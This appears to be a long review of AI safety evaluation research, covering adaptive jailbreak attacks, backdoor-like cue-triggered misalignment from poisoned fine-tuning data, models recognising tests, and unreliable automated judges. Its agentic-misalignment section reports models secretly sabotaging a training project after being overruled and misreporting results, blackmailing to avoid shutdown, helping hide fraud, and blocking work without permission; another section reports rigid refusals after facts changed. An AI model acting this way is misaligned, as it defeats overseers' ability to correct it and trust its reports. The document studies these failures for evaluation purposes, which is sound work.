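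The same calculation is less useful for text, because text consists of separate words or pieces of words. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't move part of the way from one word to another. According to Nasr and colleagues, small changes in wording can also have large and unpredictable effects on a model's behaviour. Researchers rarely limit what the attacker may write, so the program has far too many possible inputs to try.

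The attacker's goal is also harder to define. No formula can determine whether an answer is harmful, so an attack program may aim for a simpler target, such as a reply that begins by agreeing to help, though such a reply can still contain nothing dangerous.

Human attackers can use strategies that are hard to turn into an algorithm, such as building up social pressure over a conversation. On a selection of defences and scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in their red-teaming competition collectively succeeded every time. More than 500 people took part, so their advantage may come partly from making more attempts.

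If a strong automated attack on an image classifier fails, the evaluator has reasonable evidence that the classifier resists changes to the image within the chosen limit. A failed automated attack on a language model is weaker evidence, because the evaluator often can't tell whether the model is robust or the search was poor. An adaptive test can therefore overstate safety too.

### Does training against changing attacks narrow the gap?

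In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained three open models to answer a jailbreak as they would answer the same harmful request asked plainly. The training jailbreaks were fixed, but each model learned from its own answers, which changed during training.

The method starts with two copies of the model. One copy, the teacher, stays unchanged and receives the plain harmful request, which it normally refuses. The other, the student, receives the same request as a jailbreak and writes an answer. For each token in that answer, training tries to reduce

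log P(token | jailbreak, student) − log P(token | plain request, teacher)

where both probabilities also depend on the answer so far. If the student starts to comply, the teacher gives those words a low probability, the difference is large, and training makes the student less likely to write them again.

Han and colleagues compared this with a simpler method, which fine-tunes the model on refusals that the teacher wrote beforehand. They tested both methods with one fixed jailbreak per harmful goal, then with an adaptive attacker. The attacker was another language model, which they trained separately against each target and allowed up to 40 tries per goal. None of the test goals appeared in the defence's training, and the same judge scored both tests with the same threshold. Each cell in the table shows the success rate of the fixed jailbreaks, then the share of goals the adaptive attacker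 achieved.

| Model | No extra training | Fixed refusals | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.6% → 95% | 0% → 16.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8% → 100% | 4.1% → 12.0% | 0% → 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.2% → 94% | 0% → 0% | 1.1% → 0% |

The gap between the fixed and adaptive tests was about 60 points without extra training, and it almost disappeared after training on the model's own answers. Both versions of Qwen3-4B scored 0% on the fixed test, so that test could not show which method was better. The adaptive attacker achieved 14 of 83 goals against one version and none against the other.

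This comparison is closer to like-for-like than the previous two, although the adaptive attacker still had up to 40 times as many tries. The attacker's low success rates may also partly reflect its own limits. Han and colleagues gave it examples of the same style of jailbreak they used in training, so it may have searched mostly among attacks that the defence had learned to resist. It also learned from the judge's scores, and every refusal scored zero, so if a model refused every attempt, the attacker would have had nothing to guide its search.

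Some of the safety gains came with a large loss of capability. After training on fixed refusals, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 90.6% to 6.8%, so its perfect safety score is of little use. Training it on its own answers lowered its accuracy only to 88.4%, but the same method caused a substantial drop in Qwen3-8B's accuracy, from 80.8% to 59.2%.

He and colleagues changed the training attacks instead. They trained a program to write successful prompt injections against Qwen3-4B, then added its attacks to the model's training data. They report that the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and that of an adaptive attack fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. However, the success rate of one attack family held out of training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The training therefore improved security overall, but the adaptive attack's success rate was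 still about 20 percentage points higher than the average for unseen fixed attacks, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 61.9% to 49.5%.

The attacking program had mostly repeated two kinds of attack that worked. He and colleagues then rewarded it for finding new strategies as well, and trained the agent to check that each action followed from the user's task. With this method, six adaptive attacks succeeded on average 2.9% of the time on one model and 3.75% on the other, and none reached 10%. The samples were again small, and three successes in 40 cases are compatible with a true rate of about 20%.

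Neither study adapted its training attacks to the defence as it improved. Han and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks, and He and colleagues used a program that attacked an unchanging, undefended copy of the model. Nasr and colleagues argue that meaningful robustness has come only from training that creates new attacks at every step, as adversarial training for image classifiers does, and that it extends only to the kinds of attack used in training. The results for language models are encouraging, but they don't show what would happen if the attacker and the defender kept adapting to each other.

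### Is an unlimited attacker a fair standard?

One objection to strong adaptive tests is that real attackers have limited time, money and skill. Rando and colleagues mention the related view that a complex system of defences could be secure enough even if it only makes a successful attack unlikely.

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a lot of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, rather than how hard it is to break. Computer security researchers usually make the same assumption. Defences like encryption still count as secure under it, because breaking them would take more computing power than anyone has. But Nasr and colleagues say that a defence doesn't offer that kind of security if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

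Much smaller budgets can be enough. Han and colleagues trained nine attackers on a single graphics processor in about 45 hours, or about five hours each. Against the models without extra training, these attackers achieved at least 94% of the harmful goals within 40 tries per goal. An organised group could easily afford that much computing time, and so could many individuals.

The objection is stronger when the concern is casual misuse. A defence that raises the number of tries needed from one to 1,000 may stop most people who would otherwise succeed. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks, even though their adaptive attacks got past every detector they tested. An evaluator can measure this benefit by reporting success rates after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries, or by estimating the cost of a successful attack, as the research organisation FAR.AI does.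 But that cost applies to the first person to find an attack. If they publish a working prompt, the next person may need only one try.

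## Can a model behave well in tests and differently when the context changes?

The attackers in the previous section all wanted something the model should refuse. Evaluators probing for misalignment instead vary the situation, such as the format of a request or the model's task, and check whether the model misbehaves when nobody has asked for harm.

### Misbehaviour that depends on a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) created models that pass standard tests but misbehave when a prompt contains a certain cue. They were studying ways to prevent the emergent misalignment that can follow fine-tuning on insecure code. One was to mix the insecure code with harmless data (ordinary user requests with answers from GPT-4.1). They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with different shares of insecure code, using at least three random seeds for each.

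They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and collected 100 answers to each. They did this once with the plain questions and once with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string. The template resembles the coding tasks in the insecure data but is unrelated to the questions. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

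| Insecure code in the training mix | Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any share up to 90% | plain | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| 20% | with template | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | with template | 25.0% | 43.3% |

With only 10% harmless data in the mix, GPT-4o looked almost completely aligned on the plain questions, but it gave misaligned answers more than 50 times as often with the template. Some misalignment remained with as little as 5% insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in a third model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

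The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the prompts involved the sea, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time to a question about making money in the maritime industry and 8.7% of the time to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. Its score on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, matched the original model's, so that test would not have revealed the problem either.

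Training on harmless data after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two. Dubiński and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4o that had been fine-tuned only on insecure code on a further 10,000 harmless examples. Misaligned answers fell to about 0.1% on the plain questions and 0.41% with the template. With the template, that was about 10 answers in 2,400, mostly on two of the eight questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

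Dubiński and colleagues describe their setup as small-scale and artificial. They chose the bad data themselves and knew which cues to try, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary training creates such a problem. But they argue that bad examples can get into real training data by accident or sabotage, and that harmless data would then dilute them much as it did in the experiments. They also say the preventive measures are still worth using, because these often remove the misalignment that appears without a cue and reduce the rest.

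### Why more questions of the same kind would not help

Suppose a share q of the requests in a test contain the cue. The model misbehaves at rate a without the cue and at rate b with it, so the overall rate is

(1 − q) × a + q × b

For GPT-4o with 20% insecure code, a is at most 0.4% and b is 22.3%. None of the standard questions contain the template, so q is zero and the test measures only a, no matter how many of these questions the developer adds.

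A few accidental cues in the test set would hardly help the developer find the problem. If one question in 1,000 contained the cue, the overall failure rate would rise by 0.02 percentage points. She would need about 4,500 questions on average to see one failure caused by the cue, and by then she might also have 18 ordinary failures to sort through. But if 10% of requests in deployment contained the cue, the overall failure rate would be about 2.6%, more than six times the test result.

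Holding out part of the fine-tuning data wouldn't solve the problem either. The held-out part would include insecure code, and the developer might notice that the model writes it. But it would not include questions about money or personal wishes in a coding template, because the fine-tuning data has none. To find the misalignment, she would have to combine features of that data, such as its formats and subjects, with questions from elsewhere.

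She can only do this for cues she thinks of, and some are hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the bad training examples to make the bad behaviour look appropriate. They want the model to misbehave only when it receives that instruction. In one case, the bad data taught GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler whenever a question had a particular format, and the added instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing.

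This suppressed the Hitler persona in nine of ten training runs when there was no system prompt. With the training instruction as the system prompt, those nine models claimed to be Hitler almost every time, compared with 31% for models trained without that instruction. An instruction *never* to adopt an unexpected character, which few developers would think to test, also brought the persona back at substantial rates.

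### When a model recognizes the test

The test itself can be the cue that changes a model's behaviour. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested, which researchers call test recognition or evaluation awareness. OpenAI defines a related habit, metagaming, as reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms outside the scenario's story. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports metagaming in 62% to 76% of samples from OpenAI's alignment tests but in only 0.12% of production traffic (real use).

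In December 2026, OpenAI reported that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The usual concern is the opposite, that models behave better when they recognize a test, so the score overstates their safety.

All six models studied in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) respected warnings less often in a safety test than in similar situations in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. The real cases came from anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

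The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised that they were being tested. They respected the warning in 46.1% of test attempts overall, in 61.3% of those where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% of those where they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injections. An agent that expects a planted instruction may well mistake a genuine warning for one and ignore it.

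These figures alone can't show that the guesses caused the behaviour, since harder cases might produce both wrong guesses and failures. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective raised its score substantially, and telling it the wrong objective lowered the score.

This shows that a model's beliefs about a test can change its score, but those beliefs may not explain the whole gap. Infobae notes that the production cases only roughly matched the test cases. Some of the production cases may have been easier.

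The test was still useful for comparing models, since OpenAI says that those with better test scores also tended to do better in production. But production scores were 10 to 37 points higher than test scores, so a model that respects warnings in 50% of test cases might do so in 60% to 87% of production cases. Two models whose test scores differ by less than 27 points could also rank in the opposite order in production.

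Recognising a test can make a model look safer. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activations so that the model was less likely to say it was in a test. In some scenarios, this made misaligned actions more likely.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a task that offered a chance to cheat. The line told the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, but the result suggests that a finding about one version of a model may not hold for the next. It may differ from Hsu and Arnesen's result partly because the added line hinted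 at what the benchmark measured.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that one sentence announcing an alignment test changed both models' judgements about war and the rule those judgements seemed to follow. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues that added or removed remarks about being tested in open models' reasoning and found at most small effects on the answers. Because recognising a test can raise a model's score, lower it or leave it about the same, developers have no standard correction to apply.

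### Making tests harder to recognize

A more direct remedy is to give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. Much of this work uses Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. One language model, the auditor, plays the users and simulates the software tools while the tested model works on its assigned task. The auditor can reveal the test by inventing suspiciously convenient tools or behaving as no real user would.

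Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a more realistic simulation for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The simulation imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, including its tools and the way it manages long sessions. To check its realism, they summarized tasks from records of AISI staff using Claude Code and ran the same tasks in the simulation. They then showed models one real and one simulated session and asked which came from a test. Most of the models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

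The alignment tests were easier to recognize. The model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. All the models that Souly and colleagues asked could tell these tests from real sessions at better than chance, often because the stakes were unusually high. They call this task-driven recognition, and environment-driven recognition when an unrealistic user or tool reveals the test. Better simulation can reduce environment-driven recognition, but task-driven recognition is harder to reduce because the sensitive task is often what the test is meant to examine.

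When the task itself makes a model suspect it is being tested, that suspicion distorts the result less if the same task would also arouse it in real use, because the model would then reason the same way in both settings. This is hard to check for now because models probably don't do many of these high-stakes jobs yet.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed cases of sabotage by the four models they tested: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned this, but Souly and colleagues couldn't see its reasoning. They also acknowledge that a model might commit sabotage only when it is very confident it won't be caught, and such a model could have passed all their tests.

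Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) makes tests more realistic in two ways. A classifier checks each of the auditor's moves before the tested model receives it and sends it back for rewriting if it seems implausible. Anthropic also rewrote the instructions the auditor uses to build its scenarios, adding background detail and making opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious. On Claude models, the classifier lowered test recognition by a median of 37.2%, the new instructions by 21.7%, and the two together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so a model that mentioned a test in 40% of conversations would still do so in about 21% with both changes.

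For most models, misaligned behaviour remained about as common as before. Recognizing a test might have had little effect on behaviour in these scenarios, or the models might still have recognized many tests without saying so. Anthropic developed both measures by studying cases where models said they recognized a test, and it has no firm evidence about cases where they recognized one but didn't say so.

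Several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but this was probably not a sign of better behaviour. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the opportunities to act, which now came later and among more routine material. An evaluator who makes a scenario more realistic therefore has to check that the model noticed the opportunity before counting its inaction as a pass.

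Realism measures also go out of date. OpenAI says that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Replaying real conversations helps. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the rate at which models identified these replays as tests was much closer to the rate in production than it was for traditional tests. But when the model is an agent, its tools' responses must be simulated, and inconsistencies in them can still reveal that it is being tested.

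### New scenarios after models pass the old ones

In 2025, researchers reported that models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down in simulated scenarios. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those scenarios. Its models may have become less likely to behave harmfully in general, or only in situations like the published ones.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in new scenarios and found four kinds. Agents secretly changed code, helped a user hide fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later decisions, and coached people to disclose confidential information.

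In the code scenario, the agent works at an AI company on a training project that will remove a model's ability to report objections about its treatment. The agent has already objected, and the project leader has decided to go ahead. In one trial, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the training data with zeros so that the training appeared to succeed but had no effect. It then reported a normal result and admitted the change only when the leader asked direct questions.

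Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs, secretly in 11 of them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly, but 20 runs per model are too few to rule out a true rate of up to about 16%.

Open interference was much more common than secret interference. In 100 runs, the five Claude models made no secret changes, which would have been the worst outcome in this scenario, but in 39 runs they blocked or altered the work without permission and told the team. The rate of open interference ranged from 2 in 20 runs for Opus 4.7 to 13 in 20 for Opus 4.6.

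The results from the new scenario don't show whether the fixes for blackmail carried over. Lynch and colleagues didn't run it on the models that had failed the 2025 tests, so there is no earlier result to compare with. They also searched for scenarios that produced failures, and refined this one mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that another model's low rate may mean only that they hadn't found the version most likely to make it fail. It would be better to test models from before and after the fixes on new scenarios that weren't tuned to either group.

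Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, too small a difference to support a conclusion. Recognition might especially improve models' results on published scenarios. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that models may act more safely because they learned about evaluations in training, even when they never mention being evaluated.

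Small differences within a scenario can also change the outcome. In the fraud scenario, a company founder asks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to send investors misleading notices about how much money they will receive. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notices and later deleted the record of a suspicious payment to the founder, but refused to rewrite the board minutes. In another, it refused to send the notices. In a third, it sent them, then found stronger evidence of fraud and warned the investors even though the founder had ordered it not to. A developer who saw only the second run would have thought the model handled fraud well.

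Some evidence suggests that fixes can carry over from tests to real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a new long-running model found failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. It says that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour once it redeployed the model. Because the tests came from the same kind of work the model returned to, the improvements were more likely to carry over to that work than to an unfamiliar job.

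### When the safe action changes

Many models in the code scenario acted when they should have deferred to people. A model can also fail by following a safety rule after the facts have changed. For example, a rule might tell an agent to wait for approval before stopping any process on a company's server. This is normally sensible, but if malware is encrypting the company's files, waiting allows it to encrypt more of them.

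Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested 12 models on 351 pairs of multiple-choice questions like this. Both questions in a pair offer the same actions, but the second adds a short update that makes the normally safe action harmful. The main measure is

P(model keeps the old action after the update | model chose it before the update)

It counts only cases where the model was right at first, so it separates failure to adapt from ordinary mistakes. Choi and Kwon also gave the models commonsense questions with similar updates but no safety issue. The table shows how often five of the models kept the old answer.

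| Model | Safety questions | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.8% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6% | 21.8% |
| Average of all 12 | 32.4% | 15.1% |

All 12 models kept the old answer more often on safety questions. Faulty questions are unlikely to explain this, since human reviewers judged 94.3% of a sample valid.

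High scores before the update did not reliably indicate how the models would behave after it. On dilemmas about scarce resources, every model chose the safe action more than 91% of the time before the update, but between 13.7% and 90.0% of those correct choices became persistent errors afterwards, depending on the model. More accurate models tended to have higher rates of persistent errors on these questions (a correlation of about 0.6), although with 12 models that could be chance.

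Choi and Kwon examined 121 written answers in which 11 models had failed to adapt to an update. Ten of the models still mentioned the update every time, and Llama-3.1-8B mentioned it 59% of the time. In 76% of the answers, the model said it would refuse that kind of action whatever the circumstances.

Some of this rigidity may be useful. The questions assume that the update is true, but a real agent may not know that, and an attacker could invent an emergency to get it to break a rule. In some failures, the model rejected the update as false or manipulative. Developers who train a model to adapt more readily to updates should also test whether it has become easier to deceive with false ones.

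Choi and Kwon also tried leaving the decision to a separate checker. In 24 scenarios where an agent's normally safe action had become harmful, standard guardrails, which check only the action, caught none of the errors. A checker that also received the current state of the system caught all 24, with no false alarms on correct interventions. The sample is small, and the checker works only if its information about the system is accurate.

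## Can automated judges be trusted on the outputs that attacks produce?

Many of the failure rates in the previous sections come from an automated judge, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of outputs by hand. Developers validate a judge much as they validate a model, by measuring how often it agrees with human labels on a held-out set of outputs. The result applies only to outputs of the same kind, but attacks change what the tested model writes. The model may comply only in part, drift onto another subject, or produce garbled text that was rare in the validation set.

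### How a judge's errors change the reported rate

Suppose 20 of a model's 1,000 outputs are unsafe. On ordinary outputs, the judge catches 90% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. It therefore flags 67 outputs, 18 unsafe and 49 safe, which gives a failure rate of 6.7% instead of the true 2%.

Now suppose that the outputs come from an attack and the judge catches only 50% of the unsafe ones. It flags 10 unsafe outputs and, as before, 49 safe ones, for a total of 59. The reported rate falls only from 6.7% to 5.9%, although the judge misses ten unsafe outputs instead of two. Its accuracy also falls only slightly, from 94.9% to 94.1%, because nearly all the outputs are safe.

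An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the total. The reported rate is the catch rate times the true rate, plus the false-positive rate times the share of safe outputs. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (catch rate − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since the 1970s to correct for faulty screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. It gives 2% in both cases: (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5) in the first and (5.9 − 5) / (50 − 5) in the second.

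The second answer is right only because it uses the catch rate for attacked outputs. With the old rate of 90%, the evaluator would get 1.1%, about half the true figure. A change in the false-positive rate causes a larger error when failures are rare. If the judge still caught 90% of unsafe outputs but wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones, it would flag 11.6% of all outputs. With the old error rates, the formula would then give 7.8%, nearly four times the true rate.

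Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of failures differs between the labelled outputs and the test outputs. However, they assume that the judge's two error rates are the same in both sets, and an attack can change those rates.

A judge's error rates can also differ between the models being tested. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from biology questions rather than safety. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but one judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points lower. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points lower, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma wrote them. When a judge is poor, the correction divides by a small number, which magnifies any mistake in the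 error rates. A different correction, which used labels from each model separately, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

### How accurate are judges on attacked outputs?

The most direct evidence on safety judges comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. It describes three shifts that could mislead a judge:

- Attack shift: an attack distorts the tested model's output.
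- Model shift: a judge validated on one model's outputs has to score another's, which may have a different style.
- Data shift: some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognize than explicit violence.

The researchers tested four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. They sent each request plainly and also used four published attacks. The researchers and hired labellers then rated 6,642 of the outputs from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance, and counted ratings of 3 or higher as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 of these themselves. When they reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with the labellers 95% of the time about whether the output was harmful.

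They compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier. For the main comparison they chose equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly better, at 53% to 57% (the paper gives both figures).

The three shifts also interacted. On answers to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B but 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. No attack was consistently the hardest to judge, so an evaluator couldn't measure how an attack affected a judge's accuracy on one model's outputs and assume the same effect for another model. Moving the threshold would not have helped much. On Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, JailJudge's AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

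These results don't show that judges guess at random in every safety test, because the researchers labelled only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT's, had already flagged as harmful. This filter saved labour but removed most of the plain refusals, which any judge would have scored correctly. Accuracy was also poor on answers to plain requests, which suggests that the filter, as well as the attacks, made the sample difficult. The paper gives no accuracy figure for unfiltered outputs. It contrasts its results with the very high agreement with human raters in earlier validation studies, but those used different samples. It also can't show how many unsafe outputs StrongREJECT's judge missed, because the filter excluded them.

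In the filtered sample, only about 22% of that judge's flags were right. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the flagged outputs harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper swaps the percentages printed beside those counts, but it also reports that the lowest ratings were the most common, which supports the counts.

False flags matter most for attacks that make many attempts, such as Best-of-N, which made up to 10,000 per request. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that were correct. This simpler correction removes false flags but doesn't add back the failures the judge missed. In the worked example, it would give 18 failures with the better catch rate and 10 with the worse one, when the true number is 20 in both cases.

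### How much does the choice of judge matter?

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing judging methods on the same 330 outputs from GPT-4o mini. The outputs came from 11 attack methods and excluded obvious refusals. Human raters counted an attack as successful only if the output gave a complete and relevant answer to the original harmful question, and 22% of the outputs met that standard.

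The eight methods were right 29% to 81% of the time. Labelling every attack a failure would be right 78% of the time, and only three methods beat that. The table shows four of the eight, along with JailMeter, the researchers' own method. The last column can be calculated from the other two and the 22% share of attacks that succeeded.

| Judging method | Successful attacks caught | Flags that were right | Success rate it would report |
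|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar | 98.6% | 23.6% | 92% |
| HarmBench, with GPT-4o mini | 80.8% | 52.7% | 34% |
| StrongREJECT, with GPT-4o mini | 25.7% | 69.2% | 8% |
| Llama Guard, as used in one attack paper | 0% | none flagged | 0% |
| JailMeter | 94.5% | 93.2% | 22% |

With the model, the attacks and the outputs all unchanged, the reported success rate could be anything from 0% to 92%.

JailMeter splits an output into pieces, extracts those that help answer the original question, and judges only those. Without the extraction steps its accuracy fell from 97.3% to 87.9%, so irrelevant text seems to mislead judges. But the comparison with other methods favours JailMeter, because the human labels follow the definition of success that it was built to apply, while some of the other methods look for a breach of a company's policy or for any sign of compliance. The human standard in *A Coin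 Flip for Safety* was also looser, and would count a partial answer full of caveats as harmful, whereas JailMeter's standard would count it as a failed attack. Some of the disagreement between judges therefore comes from different definitions of success, and better judges wouldn't remove it.

Huang and colleagues also re-ran the 11 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models and scored the outputs with a smaller version of JailMeter. Some attacks succeeded much less often than their inventors had reported. The researchers attribute this to the attacks rewording a request so much that its meaning changes, so the model agrees to help but answers a different question. That is plausible, but they used their own 60 questions and did not rescore the original outputs, so differences in questions, attack budgets or tested models may explain part of the drop.

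Larger samples show smaller but still important effects. Beyer and colleagues scored about 5.3 million outputs with HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT's judge. The gap between the two judges' attack success rates varied by up to 25% for specific attacks and up to 24% across four versions of Mistral 7B. A developer who compared two of those versions could measure a difference in safety that came mostly from the judge.

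Commercial security testing has the same problem. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) studied Garak, a free program that sends a model many kinds of attack and reports a success rate for each. Most of Garak's built-in evaluators follow simple rules, such as searching for refusal phrases. The researchers scored each of 23,000 outputs from three models with both the built-in evaluator and a language model, Grok-4.1. Disagreement between the two ranged from 1.3% to 97% across 25 attack categories. It exceeded 5% in 22 categories and 50% in six.

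Two judges can disagree often and still produce similar success rates if their errors cancel, so these figures don't show how far the rates moved. Erez and colleagues say that reported rates can vary by up to 33% in either direction. They derived this range of possible error from how often Grok disagreed with a third language model, GPT-5.2, which they used as the reference. They did not observe rates changing by that much. Grok agreed with the reference 89% of the time and the built-in evaluators 72%, although the built-in evaluators did better in four of the 22 unstable categories. The reference is also an automated judge, and the human check on it was small. One of the researchers labelled 200 outputs and agreed with it on 93%.

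### What can evaluators do about it?

The most reliable remedy is to have people label a random sample of outputs from every combination of model and attack. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 by hand for each new attack or defence, which is enough to detect a judge that has broken down but too few to correct a low failure rate. In the worked example, if the evaluator estimated the judge's error rates from 100 safe and 100 unsafe outputs, the corrected rate of 2% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, mostly because 100 safe outputs are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. If she instead ignored the judge and had people label 200 random outputs, the margin would be about 2 points.

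To improve on that when the true failure rate is 2%, a judge must be right about 98% of the time on both safe and unsafe outputs, according to the same formulas. This holds even if the judge can score an unlimited number of outputs. A weaker judge is enough when failures are closer to half of all outputs.

The sample also has to include outputs that the judge didn't flag. In the second case of the worked example, ten of the 941 unflagged outputs are failures. A random sample of 100 unflagged outputs would contain about one failure on average, and none about a third of the time. Checking only flagged outputs takes less work but can't reveal a fall in the catch rate.

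Using several judges helps less than it might seem. In Erez and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of three language models was right 88.1% of the time, slightly less than the best of the three alone. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports requests on which its four judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. When three of the judges were wrong about an output, the fourth tended to be wrong too, with an accuracy as low as 17%. Disagreement is still a useful sign that a person should check an output, but people also need to check some unanimous verdicts.

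The same paper suggests collecting several flagged outputs for each harmful request instead of stopping at the first. If 27% of flags are correct, as in the first case of the worked example, five independent flags would include at least one real failure 79% of the time. Flags on the same request are often wrong for the same reason, so the true figure is probably lower. The paper also offers a set of 41 requests that are easier to judge, on which average accuracy rose to 70%. The researchers chose these requests by the judges' accuracy on the same labels, so accuracy may be lower on new outputs. A test limited to these requests would also leave out the kinds of harm that judges recognize least reliably.

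Researchers can publish the outputs their attacks produce along with the success rates, so that others can rescore the outputs with a better judge or a different definition of harm. Some outputs are too dangerous to release openly, but trusted evaluators could have access to them. Rescoring can't fully correct for the original judge's errors if that judge guided the search. If an attack stopped because the judge wrongly marked an output as harmful, others can't tell from the published outputs whether the attack would have found a real failure had it continued.

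## How do evaluators test whether safety behaviour generalises?

Developers combine several tests because no single one covers unfamiliar requests, unfamiliar situations and determined attackers. OpenAI says it runs fixed tests for known failures, observes models doing real work, and uses AI systems called auditor agents to search for new failures.

### Fixed tests, real use and auditor agents

OpenAI often builds a fixed test after finding a way that a model fails. Its tests for GPT-6.2 check, for example, whether an agent bypasses an explicit denial, hides an obstacle that kept it from finishing a task, or carries out unauthorized requests from other agents. Because every model gets the same tasks, OpenAI can compare generations and notice when an old problem returns. The score estimates how often a model fails in situations like those in the test. It doesn't measure how common the failure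 is in ordinary work, because OpenAI designed the situations to provoke it.

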